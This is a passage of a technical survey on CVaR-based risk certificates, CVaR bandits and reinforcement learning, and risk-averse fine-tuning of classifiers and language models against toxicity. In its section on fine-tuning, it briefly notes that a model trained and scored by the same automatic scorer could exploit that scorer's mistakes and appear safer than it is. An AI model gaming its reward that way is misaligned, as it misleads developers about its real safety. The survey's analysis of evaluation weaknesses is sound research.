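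Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest for testing, with α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 and CVaR targets from 0.15 to 0.35. Their method and two versions of quantile risk control all kept CVaR within the target on average. Theirs came closest to the target and needed the fewest generated responses, and its advantage grew as α shrank. With 6,000 prompts for calibration, even α = 0.1 leaves 600 in the tail, which favours a normal approximation.

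The original Detoxify model rated these responses in place of people, and versions retrained on biased data were used as the automatic scorer, so the results don't show how well the method works with real human ratings. The certificate also assigns zero loss to a prompt with no acceptable response, and therefore covers a system that declines to answer such prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest generating responses until one passes, but the certificate doesn't cover this if the search goes beyond the original number of attempts.

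### Counting where future losses can fall

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, aim for tight limits that hold in small samples. Their argument starts from the fact that n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If m future cases come from the same distribution, every way of distributing their losses among the bins is equally likely, with probability

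m! n! / (m + n)!.

With two calibration losses and two future losses, there are six equally likely ways to divide the four ranks between the groups, so both future losses exceed both calibration losses with probability 1/6. With n = 200 calibration losses and m = 500 future losses, at least one future loss exceeds every calibration loss with probability 5/7.

The method draws many of these distributions at random. For each, it rounds every future loss up to the top of its bin, which is B for the highest bin, and computes the CVaR. The (1 − δ)-quantile of the results is the certificate. It covers the CVaR of a particular batch of m future cases, not of the population. Shi and colleagues treat the population as the limit when m goes to infinity. (Their formula for that limit rounds losses down instead of up, apparently by mistake.)

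The proof has a gap because the distributions are equally likely only on average over calibration sets, not for each one. If the calibration losses happen to be low, for example, more future losses will fall in the highest bins. This matters because the certificate depends on the calibration losses.

The certificate is still valid for the population mean because it equals Gaffke's limit, but it can fail for CVaR. One example has α = 0.1 and a loss that is 0 with probability 0.9, 0.5 with probability 0.099 and 1 with probability 0.001. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 then minimizes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. A simulated distribution reaches the true CVaR only if the formula's values at both 0 and 0.5 do, which happens too rarely. In very large samples, a 95% certificate for the population is too low about 17% of the time, though only slightly. The same problem affects finite batches much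 larger than the calibration set.

The experiments show no sign of this problem. Shi and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times with 200 calibration cases, 500 test cases, α = 0.2, a CVaR target of 0.4 and 90% confidence. The loss was the share of true labels, or of tumour pixels, that the model missed. Coverage is the share of trials in which the CVaR on the test cases did not exceed the target.

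| Task | Shi and colleagues: coverage | Shi and colleagues: average distance from target | Truncated Berk–Jones: coverage | Truncated Berk–Jones: average distance from target | Chen and colleagues: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour segmentation | 0.935 | 0.120 | 1.000 | 0.324 | 0.844 |
| Labelling images | 0.959 | 0.082 | 1.000 | 0.325 | 0.841 |
| Recognizing emotions in text | 0.925 | 0.139 | 1.000 | 0.336 | 0.844 |

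A method that comes closer to the target is less overcautious. On the image task, the truncated Berk–Jones method needed an average of 6.8 labels per image to meet the target, while Shi and colleagues' method needed only 3.3.

Chen and colleagues' method fell short of the required 0.9 coverage in all three tasks, probably mostly because the method bounds the CVaR of the population, while the experiment measures the CVaR of 500 test cases. That sample adds random variation, so by the normal approximation, a method with exactly 90% coverage for the population would score about 0.86. Shi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small calibration set.

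## What does a CVaR objective cost in bandits and reinforcement learning?

The guarantees so far assume that the learner does not influence which data it receives. But in reinforcement learning, its choices determine which outcomes it sees. To observe 1,000 tail outcomes of one option at α = 0.01, it has to choose that option about 100,000 times and incur all 1,000 bad outcomes.

In a bandit, the simplest setting, the learner chooses one of A options, called arms, in each of K episodes and receives a random reward from that arm alone. A Markov decision process adds states. Each episode has H steps, and at each step the learner observes which of S states it is in, takes one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the total reward of an episode.

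Work in this field maximizes returns instead of minimizing losses. CVaR is then the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes, so higher is better, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for a return X becomes

CVaR = maximum over b of { b − E[(b − X)₊] / α },

where (b − X)₊ is the shortfall of the return below b. Returns lie between 0 and 1 here unless stated otherwise.

Regret is the sum, over all K episodes, of the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the learner's policy in that episode. Sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best. If regret grows like C√K, the average gap is C/√K, so about C²/ε² episodes are enough. A factor of 1/√α in regret therefore corresponds to a factor of 1/α in sample complexity.

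### Static and iterated CVaR

CVaR can be applied to a multi-step problem in two ways. Static CVaR is the CVaR of the total return. Iterated CVaR works backwards from the last step, setting each state's value to its reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value.

Suppose a driver takes a mountain road, which is icy with probability 0.1. On ice, the driver can turn back, for a return of 0.5, or carry on, which leads to a crash and a return of 0 with probability 0.1. Every trip that reaches its destination has a return of 1. At α = 0.1, the two objectives favour different policies:

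| Policy on ice | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turn back | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A driver who always carries on crashes on 1% of trips, so the worst 10% of trips have a mean return of 0.9. Under iterated CVaR, the worst 10% of outcomes on ice are all crashes, which gives the icy state a value of 0. The worst 10% of road conditions are all icy, so the whole trip also has a value of 0.

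*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) recommends static CVaR where bad situations cost money, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where they are unacceptable. Its example for the second case is an unmanned helicopter that must not crash even if its controls fail, which could happen at any moment.

Iterated CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR, although it is often described as the more cautious objective. Suppose another road is closed with probability 0.1, which forces a detour with a certain return of 0.5. When the road is open, the driver crashes with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets a return of 1. Both situations have a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.1, so the iterated CVaR is 0.5. But 4.5% of all trips end in a crash and another 10% have a return of 0.5, so the static CVaR is only 0.275. Either objective can give the lower value because iterated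 CVaR can multiply the probability of each transition by up to 1/α, while static CVaR applies that limit to each whole trip, and neither set of allowed reweightings contains the other.

### The budget variable

Static CVaR is harder to optimize because the best action can depend on earlier rewards and the current state. A planner using it can also be inconsistent over time. The driver who plans by static CVaR intends to continue over ice, but would prefer to turn back if they recalculated CVaR at α = 0.1 after meeting the ice.

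Bäuerle and Ott found a way to handle this in 2011. For a fixed b, maximizing the expression in the formula means minimizing the expected shortfall below b, which is an ordinary average. The learner treats b as a budget, subtracts each reward from it as the episode proceeds, and adds what remains to the description of the state. The shortfall at the end is the remaining budget, or zero if that is negative. Let V(s, b) be the lowest expected shortfall from state s with budget b. Then

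V(s, b) = minimum over actions of E[ V(next state, b − reward) ],

and after the last step V is b₊. This is standard dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works backwards. The learner then picks the starting budget that maximizes b − V/α.

In the driver's case, with a budget of 1, carrying on is the better choice on ice because its expected shortfall is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for turning back. Over the whole trip, the expected shortfall is 0.01, and the formula gives 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. With a budget of 0.5, turning back leaves no shortfall, and the formula gives 0.5, so the best starting budget is 1.

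V doesn't depend on α, so the same calculation works for every tail fraction. At α = 0.01, the two budgets give 0 and 0.5, so the driver should turn back. Another method, which tracks a changing tail fraction instead of a budget, lacks this advantage. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example where a single policy of that kind could be optimal for starting α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 only by taking three different actions in the same state at the same current tail fraction.

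The budget method has two drawbacks. The budget can take any value, so a practical algorithm rounds rewards to a grid, and the learner gets no signal until the end of the episode, when the shortfall becomes known. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reformulates the static problem, without approximation, to spread this signal over the steps. It proves that a version of Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns the value of each action, converges for static CVaR.

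### Optimism about the tail

A learner that always takes the arm with the best estimate can get stuck, because it may abandon an arm whose estimate is too low and never correct the mistake. Estimates that are too high are less of a problem, since the learner keeps choosing the arm and eventually sees its failures. The usual remedy is optimism, which means adding to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that arm more often.

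For CVaR bandits, Wang, Kallus and Sun, in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, subtract the bonus from the estimated mean shortfall. For an arm that the learner has chosen N times, the bonus is

√( 2α ln(AK/δ) / N ) + ln(AK/δ) / N.

The factor of α inside the root comes from the same variance argument as for a single fixed model. In both cases, applying Bernstein's inequality at the true VaR is enough in this direction, even though the learner doesn't know its value.

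Dividing the bonus by α gives the amount added to an arm's CVaR. With ten arms, a million episodes, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this amount is 0.81 after 10,000 tries of the arm and 0.21 after 100,000. The learner therefore keeps trying arms with poor records for a long time.

### What bandits cost

The regret of this algorithm is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4 √(AK/α) ln(AK/δ) + 16 (A/α) ln²(AK/δ).

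Wang, Kallus and Sun also prove that, once K is large compared with A/α, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about √((A − 1)K/α)/65 on the hardest problems. Apart from logarithms, the leading terms of the two bounds depend on A, K and α in the same way. Both include a factor of 1/√α, as does the error in estimating a single CVaR.

As with estimating a single CVaR, the hardest cases have failure rates close to α. Suppose each arm gives a reward of 0 when it fails and 1 otherwise, and one arm fails 1% of the time while another fails 0.9% of the time. At α = 0.01 their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1, but even 10,000 tries of each aren't enough to tell them apart reliably. Until the learner can tell which is better, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret.

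The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With ten arms and α = 0.01, the upper bound falls below K, the largest possible regret, only after about 20 million episodes. At one million episodes, the lower bound is about 460.

Two earlier algorithms by Tamkin and colleagues either have a factor of 1/α in their regret or require continuous rewards. Other work studies how regret grows on a given problem instead of the hardest one. One method is Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward distribution for each arm and picks the arm whose draw has the best CVaR. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) shows that, as K grows, the method's regret matches the lower bound for the given problem if rewards are bounded and the learner knows their upper bound or possible values. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) analyses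 a version for normally distributed rewards.

### Static CVaR over many steps

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gave the first regret bound for static CVaR in Markov decision processes. Its algorithm builds an optimistic model of the environment by moving a little probability from every observed transition to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The amount moved shrinks as the learner gathers data about the transition's starting state and action. When returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, regret is of order √(S³AHK)/α, up to logarithmic factors.

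The result covers every risk that applies bounded weights to the quantiles of the return, and the largest weight replaces 1/α. The proof resembles the earlier one for L-risks with bounded weights, and it also loses a factor of 1/√α for CVaR.

Wang, Kallus and Sun instead put the bonus inside the dynamic program. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, estimates the transition probabilities from counts and computes V backwards, subtracting a bonus at every step. It then picks the best starting budget and plays one episode. A bonus based on Hoeffding's inequality gives regret of order √(SAHK)/α. A bonus based on variances removes the factor of √H, because the variances of the H steps add up to the variance of the episode's shortfall.

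The dependence on α comes down to how large that variance is. The main term in the regret is of order

(1/α) √( SA × sum of the shortfall variances over K episodes ).

The regret is of order √(SAK)/α if each variance is at most 1, and improves to order √(SAK/α), which matches the lower bound, if each is at most about α. The lower bound comes from tree-shaped environments with rewards only at the end, which are effectively a bandit with about SA arms.

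Wang, Kallus and Sun could prove the smaller variance only when the return of every policy has a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some positive number. Their proof requires the learner's budget to be close to the true VaR, and without such a condition no method can reliably estimate VaR. The estimate can keep jumping between two values however large the sample is, as in the running example at α = 0.10. They left open whether the condition was necessary.

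*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) shows that the continuity assumption isn't needed, using a short argument about the same algorithm. The learner picks the budget b that maximizes b − V/α, where V is its optimistic estimate of the shortfall. A budget of 0 would score 0, so the chosen budget scores at least 0, which means V ≤ αb ≤ α. The true mean shortfall is then at most α plus the estimation error. Because the shortfall is between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed its mean, so the same bound holds for the variance wherever VaR is.

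| Result for static CVaR | Regret, up to constants and logarithms | Condition on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α | None that matters in practice |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun | √(SAK)/α | None |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun | √(SAK/α) | Density bounded away from zero |
| Chen | √(SAK/α) | None |
| Lower bound | √(SAK/α) | Hardest case |

The last three upper bounds show only the leading term and assume that the learner knows the reward distributions. Chen's full bound also contains (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α. The leading term dominates only when K is at least of order S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.01, the larger threshold is 160 billion episodes, so the bound doesn't determine what happens at realistic sample sizes.

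### Iterated CVaR and rare states

Du and colleagues study the iterated objective with rewards of up to 1 per step. Their algorithm adds a bonus of (H/α)√(ln(KHSA/δ)/N) to the estimated value of an action that the learner has taken N times in the current state. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most of order

HS √(HAK) / α × the smaller of 1/√w and 1/√(α^(H−1)),

where w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step.

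The last factor, 1/√(α^(H−1)), is about 32,000 when α = 0.1 and H = 10. It arises because iterated CVaR can raise the probability of each transition by a factor of 1/α, and an episode has H − 1 transitions. A state that the learner reaches once in a billion episodes can therefore determine a policy's value. In the driver's case, crashes happen on only 1% (α²) of trips, but they alone bring the iterated CVaR down to 0.

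A learner that has to wait for such states can't avoid needing extra samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) converts the lower bound of Du and colleagues into a sample complexity of order A/(ε²α^(H−1)) for H steps. At α = 0.1 and H = 10, this is a billion times A/ε². Static CVaR has no comparable factor because it multiplies the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/α.

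A simulator removes the exponential cost. Deng and colleagues assume a generative model, which lets the learner request a random next state for any state and action, including states that it would almost never reach by acting. Their episodes never end, but a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is below 1, so the effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible return. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from an equal number of samples for every state and action, then solves the estimated problem. It needs at most order

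SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴α²)

samples, up to logarithms, and they prove a lower bound of order

(1 − γα)SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴α).

When α is at least γ, both bounds become SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), the same as for the average return. When α is small, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/α.

If α is no larger than the smallest positive transition probability, p, CVaR at each step is the value of the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to see every possible next state once. Deng and colleagues show that this takes on the order of SA/p samples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of ε and γ.

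### Is the cost 1/α or 1/α²?

Mortensen and Talebi published a lower bound in May 2026 that would close the gap at small α in the unfavourable direction. They study optimized certainty equivalents, the family of risks that includes CVaR, in the same setting: the objective is iterated, future rewards are discounted, and the learner has a generative model. For CVaR, they state that any algorithm needs at least order

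SA / (ε²(1 − γ)²α²)

samples to find a good policy. This exceeds the bound of Deng and colleagues when α is below about (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.001, it is ten times as large.

The new bound would be surprising, since estimating a single CVaR requires only a factor of 1/α more samples. But the proof does not establish it for α below 1/3. The proof uses actions that lead to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and bounds the number of samples the learner needs to detect a small difference in p. A difference of x in p changes CVaR by x/α, which would add a factor of 1/α² to the number of samples. However, CVaR depends on p only if the probability of the bad state, 1 − p, is at most α. The proof sets p to 1/2 + α/2, which violates this condition when α is below 1/3. At α = 0.01, for example, every action leads to the bad state almost half the time, so all the actions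 have the same CVaR of zero.

When the failure probability is close to α, the same proof gives a smaller bound. Failures are then rare, so their number varies less from sample to sample, and a small difference in p is easier to detect. This cancels one factor of 1/α and leaves SA/(ε²(1 − γ)²α), which is never larger than the bound of Deng and colleagues.

The stated bound can't be right for very small α, because an algorithm can do better. Let N be the number of samples for each state and action. The values of the states under the best policy are fixed numbers between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) that don't depend on the sample. The margin for a single fixed distribution therefore applies to their CVaR at each step, with an error of order 1/((1 − γ)√(Nα)). Discounting limits the build-up of these errors to another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Learning the values to within ε thus takes about

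SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴α)

samples, up to logarithms. By a lemma in Mortensen and Talebi, choosing actions by the learned values multiplies the error by at most 2/(1 − γ), so finding a good policy takes at most about 1/(1 − γ)² times as many. For a fixed γ, the cost of a small tail fraction is therefore 1/α, as it is for a single estimate.

The upper bounds in both papers have a 1/α² factor because their proofs use Hoeffding's inequality instead of a variance-based one. Researchers have not yet settled how the sample size needed to find a policy depends on α and γ together.

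### Large problems and other kinds of feedback

Bounds that grow with the number of states are uninformative for problems where the learner rarely sees the same state twice, such as driving from camera images. Function approximation addresses this by sharing information between similar states. Deng and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues did this for static CVaR in 2023, for environments with low-rank transition probabilities, meaning that a small number of hidden features determine them. Yu Chen and colleagues studied iterated CVaR the same year, including learning from human feedback. Wang, Kallus and Sun expect their methods to extend to transitions that are linear in known features, but they consider nonlinear models harder because optimism is difficult to guarantee in every state.

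A learner may also have no numerical rewards, only people's judgments about which of two episodes is better. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies static CVaR when some of these judgments are corrupted. The learner compares every episode with the same reference episode. This shifts every policy's CVaR by the same constant, so the gaps between policies, and therefore the regret, do not change.

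All the regret bounds above concern the CVaR of returns. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead bounds the CVaR of the learner's regret, which measures how badly learning goes in the unluckiest cases. A learner can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a learner that quickly finds the policy with the best average return in every run has a low CVaR of ordinary regret, but that policy may still fail badly in its worst episodes.

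## Does training on CVaR lower the worst losses?

Minimizing CVaR may not lower the worst losses any more than minimizing the average loss does, even if a model's sample CVaR is close to its true CVaR. Minimizing the average loss may produce a model with the same CVaR, and for some loss functions it is guaranteed to.

### Right-or-wrong losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, in any set of deterministic classifiers, the one with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, whatever α is. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and the result assumes a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With that loss, CVaR = min(1, error rate/α), which never falls as the error rate rises. If the lowest error rate is below α, the same classifiers minimize both error rate and CVaR. Otherwise every classifier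 in the set has a CVaR of 1.

Developers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A confident mistake has a higher loss than a hesitant one, so minimizing CVaR can lead to a different model. But the CVaR of cross-entropy can fall because the model has become less confident, even if it makes no fewer mistakes.

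### Randomized ensembles

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is a classifier that picks one of several models at random for each case. The loss on a case is then the probability of a wrong answer, which can be a fraction. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every case. Each model has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, while the random mixture has a CVaR of 0.2 with the same 10% error rate. A randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR, measured this way, than a deterministic one with the same error rate.

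The remedy spreads errors out instead of preventing them. In the example, half of all cases now have a 20% chance of a wrong answer, whereas a single model is certain to be wrong on a tenth of them. That is fairer to the people in the worst tenth, but the number of wrong answers stays the same, and the CVaR of the actual outcomes is still 1. A user who can try again also gets more chances to cause a failure. With a 20% chance each time, five attempts produce at least one failure with probability 67%. Zhai and colleagues raise this problem for credit card applications. (In this example, a majority vote of the five models would be right every time.)

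To build such a mixture, they train a sequence of networks, giving more weight each time to cases that earlier networks got wrong. They then use a linear program to set how often each network is used, minimizing CVaR on validation data. They tested this on criminal records, celebrity photographs and two sets of small images, with 50 or 100 networks for each dataset. At small α, the mixture had a much lower test CVaR than a single network trained on the average loss. At large α, the program put nearly all the weight on the first network, and the mixture performed about the same as the single network. Where the mixture improved the tail, it was less accurate on other cases.

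### Networks that make no training errors

Once a network fits its training data perfectly, training on CVaR can't lower its training losses any further. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for a related objective, the average loss of the worst-off group, where the groups are known during training. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds placed on backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by classifying birds by their background.

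The table shows test accuracy in the worst group, in percent. The task in CelebA is to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Regularization | Trained on average loss | Trained on worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
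| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, every network reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, and the worst-group objective helped only on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement, but their own figures show one on Waterbirds. Regularization, here either a penalty on large weights set 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than usual or a much shorter training run, stops the network from fitting every case. The objective then determines which cases it fails to fit. With the average loss, these are in the small group, so regularization alone usually lowered the worst group's accuracy. Combining regularization with the worst-group objective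 raised the worst group's accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points compared with standard training.

Models still generalized worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty and the worst-group objective, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

CVaR would be a much less precise objective here because it doesn't use the group labels. The smallest groups make up between 0.7% and 1.2% of the training data, while every network in the table has an average test error above 2.5%. If the tail fraction equals the smallest group's share, the CVaR of the right-or-wrong loss is therefore 1 for every network, whether its worst-group accuracy is 7% or 88%.

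### Mislabelled cases

Zhai and colleagues warn that a CVaR learner can be very sensitive to outliers. It concentrates on cases with high losses, and mislabelled cases tend to have high losses however good the model is.

The dual representation shows that a small share of wrong labels can make it optimal for a classifier to ignore its input. Suppose a random share r of the labels in a two-class problem is flipped, and r is at least α/2. A permitted reweighting can then raise the share of flipped labels to one half, since this multiplies their probability by 1/(2r), which is at most 1/α. Under that reweighting, the labels carry no information about the correct answer, so no classifier can have an average cross-entropy below ln 2. A classifier that always gives both answers a probability of one half has a loss of exactly ln 2 on every case, so it has the lowest possible CVaR. At α = 0.01, flipping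 0.5% of the labels is enough to cause this. Ambiguity about the right answer has the same effect.

Zhai and colleagues recommend DORO, an algorithm that ignores a fraction of the highest losses in each training batch. This protects against bad labels, but it may also discard genuine extreme losses.

### Lower CVaR and worse classifiers

Curi and colleagues compare two ways of training on CVaR with ordinary training. The truncated method minimizes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula on small random batches. Only a fraction α of cases affect each step, and their gradients are multiplied by 1/α, so the steps are very noisy. The adaptive method trains a sampler to draw high-loss cases more often, and the model takes ordinary training steps on the cases it draws.

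| Task | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: CVaR | Adaptive: accuracy | Adaptive: CVaR | Truncated: accuracy | Truncated: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.85 | 3.13 | 0.85 | 1.95 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 0.76 | 2.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.94 | 2.49 | 0.94 | 2.36 | 0.59 | 2.02 |

The first two tasks use simple linear models and α = 0.01, and CIFAR-10 uses a deep network. The truncated method achieved the lowest CVaR on CIFAR-10 and on seven of the eight datasets with linear models. It did so by giving nearly equal probabilities to all answers. On the first two tasks, its CVaR is almost exactly 0.69, the loss from giving each of two answers a probability of one half. Curi and colleagues attribute the method's failure on modern learning tasks to noisy gradients. But given the argument about flipped labels, the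 objective itself may favour such models. The adaptive method produced more useful classifiers, but its CVaR was further from the minimum. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over ordinary training was small, and both had a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs.

Regression provides clearer evidence that CVaR training can work. The adaptive method had a lower test CVaR than ordinary training on all six regression datasets, three real and three synthetic. On the dataset for predicting computer performance, CVaR fell from 9.95 to 2.32, while the average loss rose from 0.30 to 0.58. The method also helped when class proportions differed between the training and test data, which Curi and colleagues arranged by removing most of the larger class from the training data only. At α = 0.1, the adaptive method was more accurate than ordinary training on seven of eight datasets and equal on the other.

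A third approach ranks the losses within each batch and trains on the highest ones. This optimizes a different risk unless the batch is large. In a batch of 64 cases with α = 0.01, empirical CVaR is the largest loss, which falls in the worst 1% of the population only about 47% of the time. Mehta and colleagues bound the resulting error for convex losses. For α below one half, their bound is proportional to 1/α − 1 and is zero only when the batch is the whole training set.

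### Fine-tuning language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the batch-ranking approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce outputs that a scoring model rates highly. The study trained GPT-2, an early model with 117 million parameters, to complete film reviews positively, or to continue online comments and web text without toxicity. Each training step generated 128 completions. The algorithm used all of them at first, then gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring 40% for reviews and 20% for comments.

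On the most negative review prompts, the average score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the most toxic prompts, it rose from 1.69 to 2.06 for comments and from 2.56 to 2.83 for web text. Higher is better for all these scores. They are averages over three runs, and the review scores varied considerably between runs. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, showed a similar gain on reviews in a single run. The "tail" here is the set of worst prompts, so the scores are averages over difficult inputs, not over the worst outputs.

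Average scores over all prompts also improved, for example from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text, which is odd for a method that gives up average performance to protect the tail. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, so another method can reach a higher average only if ordinary fine-tuning had not finished or the other model drifted further. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on reviews, and it rose further when Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger optimization in general.

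Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that accepts α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. For comparison, they used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate versions of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, at five values of α. They calculated CVaR over the worst responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. For the worst 20% of responses (α = 0.2), the mean probability of toxicity was 0.46 before fine-tuning, 0.29 after training at α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, and 0.105 after training at α = 0.1. The adjustable model also scored 0.105. For the worst 80% (α = 0.8), the versions trained at 0.9 and 0.1 were about equally toxic, so the more cautious training did not noticeably increase toxicity on this broader measure.

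Some of the film review figures in the same comparison can't be right. For the version trained at α = 0.9, Liu and colleagues report a mean probability of positive sentiment of 0.89 over the worst 80% of responses and 0.29 over the worst 20%. Since no probability exceeds 1, if the first figure is right, the second must be at least 0.56. The toxicity figures for that version are also inconsistent, but only by about 0.006.

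Both papers measure success mainly with the same automatic scorers that supplied the training rewards, so a model that learned to exploit a scorer's mistakes would look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second language model as a judge. But the judge compared their adjustable model only with untrained models and other CVaR-trained ones, so these comparisons provide no independent evidence that CVaR training beats ordinary fine-tuning. Neither paper used human raters. *TAP* (2026) has since proposed tail-aware training for agents, models that carry out real-world tasks.

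### How extreme the tested tails are

The smallest tail fraction is 0.01 in Curi and colleagues' experiments and 0.1 in the two language-model studies. An output that occurs once in a million responses is 10,000 times rarer than the first fraction and 100,000 times rarer than the second.

Setting a smaller α doesn't close this gap. Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm rounds up the number of completions it keeps, so with batches of 128 it keeps only one whenever α is below about 0.008. Setting α for a catastrophe that occurs once in a thousand responses therefore has practically the same effect as setting it for one that occurs once in a billion.

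A failure also has to occur during training before the algorithm can learn to avoid it. The comment experiment generated about 37,000 completions in total, so a failure with a probability of one in a million would appear in fewer than 4% of such runs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies this weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning and proposes training a separate sampler to produce bad outputs more often.

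## How many catastrophic outputs does a valid bound still allow?

A developer who has certified a model's CVaR may still want to know how many catastrophic outputs to expect. Suppose, to begin with, that deployment matches the test, so that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. If losses are never negative and CVaR is at most c, then for any loss t greater than c,

P(L ≥ t) ≤ αc/t.

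To see why, let p be the probability of a loss of t or more. If p were at least α, the worst fraction α of cases would consist entirely of such losses, and CVaR would be at least t, which is more than c. So p is below α, and all these losses belong to the worst fraction α. They contribute at least pt/α to CVaR, so pt/α is at most c.

With α = 0.01, c = 0.1 and t = 1, at most one output in 1,000 can be catastrophic, or a million in a billion. A CVaR bound alone can't guarantee fewer, because a model with a loss of 1 on exactly 0.1% of cases and 0 on the rest has a CVaR of 0.1.

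The formula resembles Markov's inequality, which bounds the same probability by the mean loss divided by t. In the running example, 1% of cases have a loss of 1. Markov's inequality bounds their share at 1.9%, CVaR at α = 0.05 bounds it at 1.4%, and CVaR at α = 0.02 bounds it at 1.1%. CVaR gives tighter bounds here because it excludes the moderate losses outside the tail. When every positive loss lies in the tail, α times CVaR equals the mean, so the two bounds are equal.

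A VaR bound allows more catastrophic outputs than the same bound on CVaR. If VaR at α = 0.01 is at most 0.1, up to 10 million outputs in a billion can have a loss above 0.1, and all of them could have the largest possible loss.

A developer who cares only about losses of t or more can bound their probability directly. In the earlier sample of 1,000 cases, ten of which had a loss of 1, the lowest CVaR limit was 0.40 at α = 0.05. The formula then limits the share of cases with a loss of 1 to at most 2.0%. The exact binomial limit from the same data is 1.7%.

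### Rare failures and the choice of α

For a catastrophe that either happens, with a loss of B, or doesn't, CVaR only rescales the failure rate. Requiring CVaR to be at most c, for some c below B, is the same as requiring a failure rate of at most αc/B.

A smaller α then gives no extra protection from the same test. After 1,000 failure-free cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.003. A developer can report this as a CVaR of at most 0.03B at α = 0.1 or at most 0.3B at α = 0.01, but both bounds allow three million failures in a billion outputs. The table applies the formula for failure-free samples to larger tests.

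| Failure-free test cases | 95% limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 58 billion | 5 in 100 billion | 0.05 |

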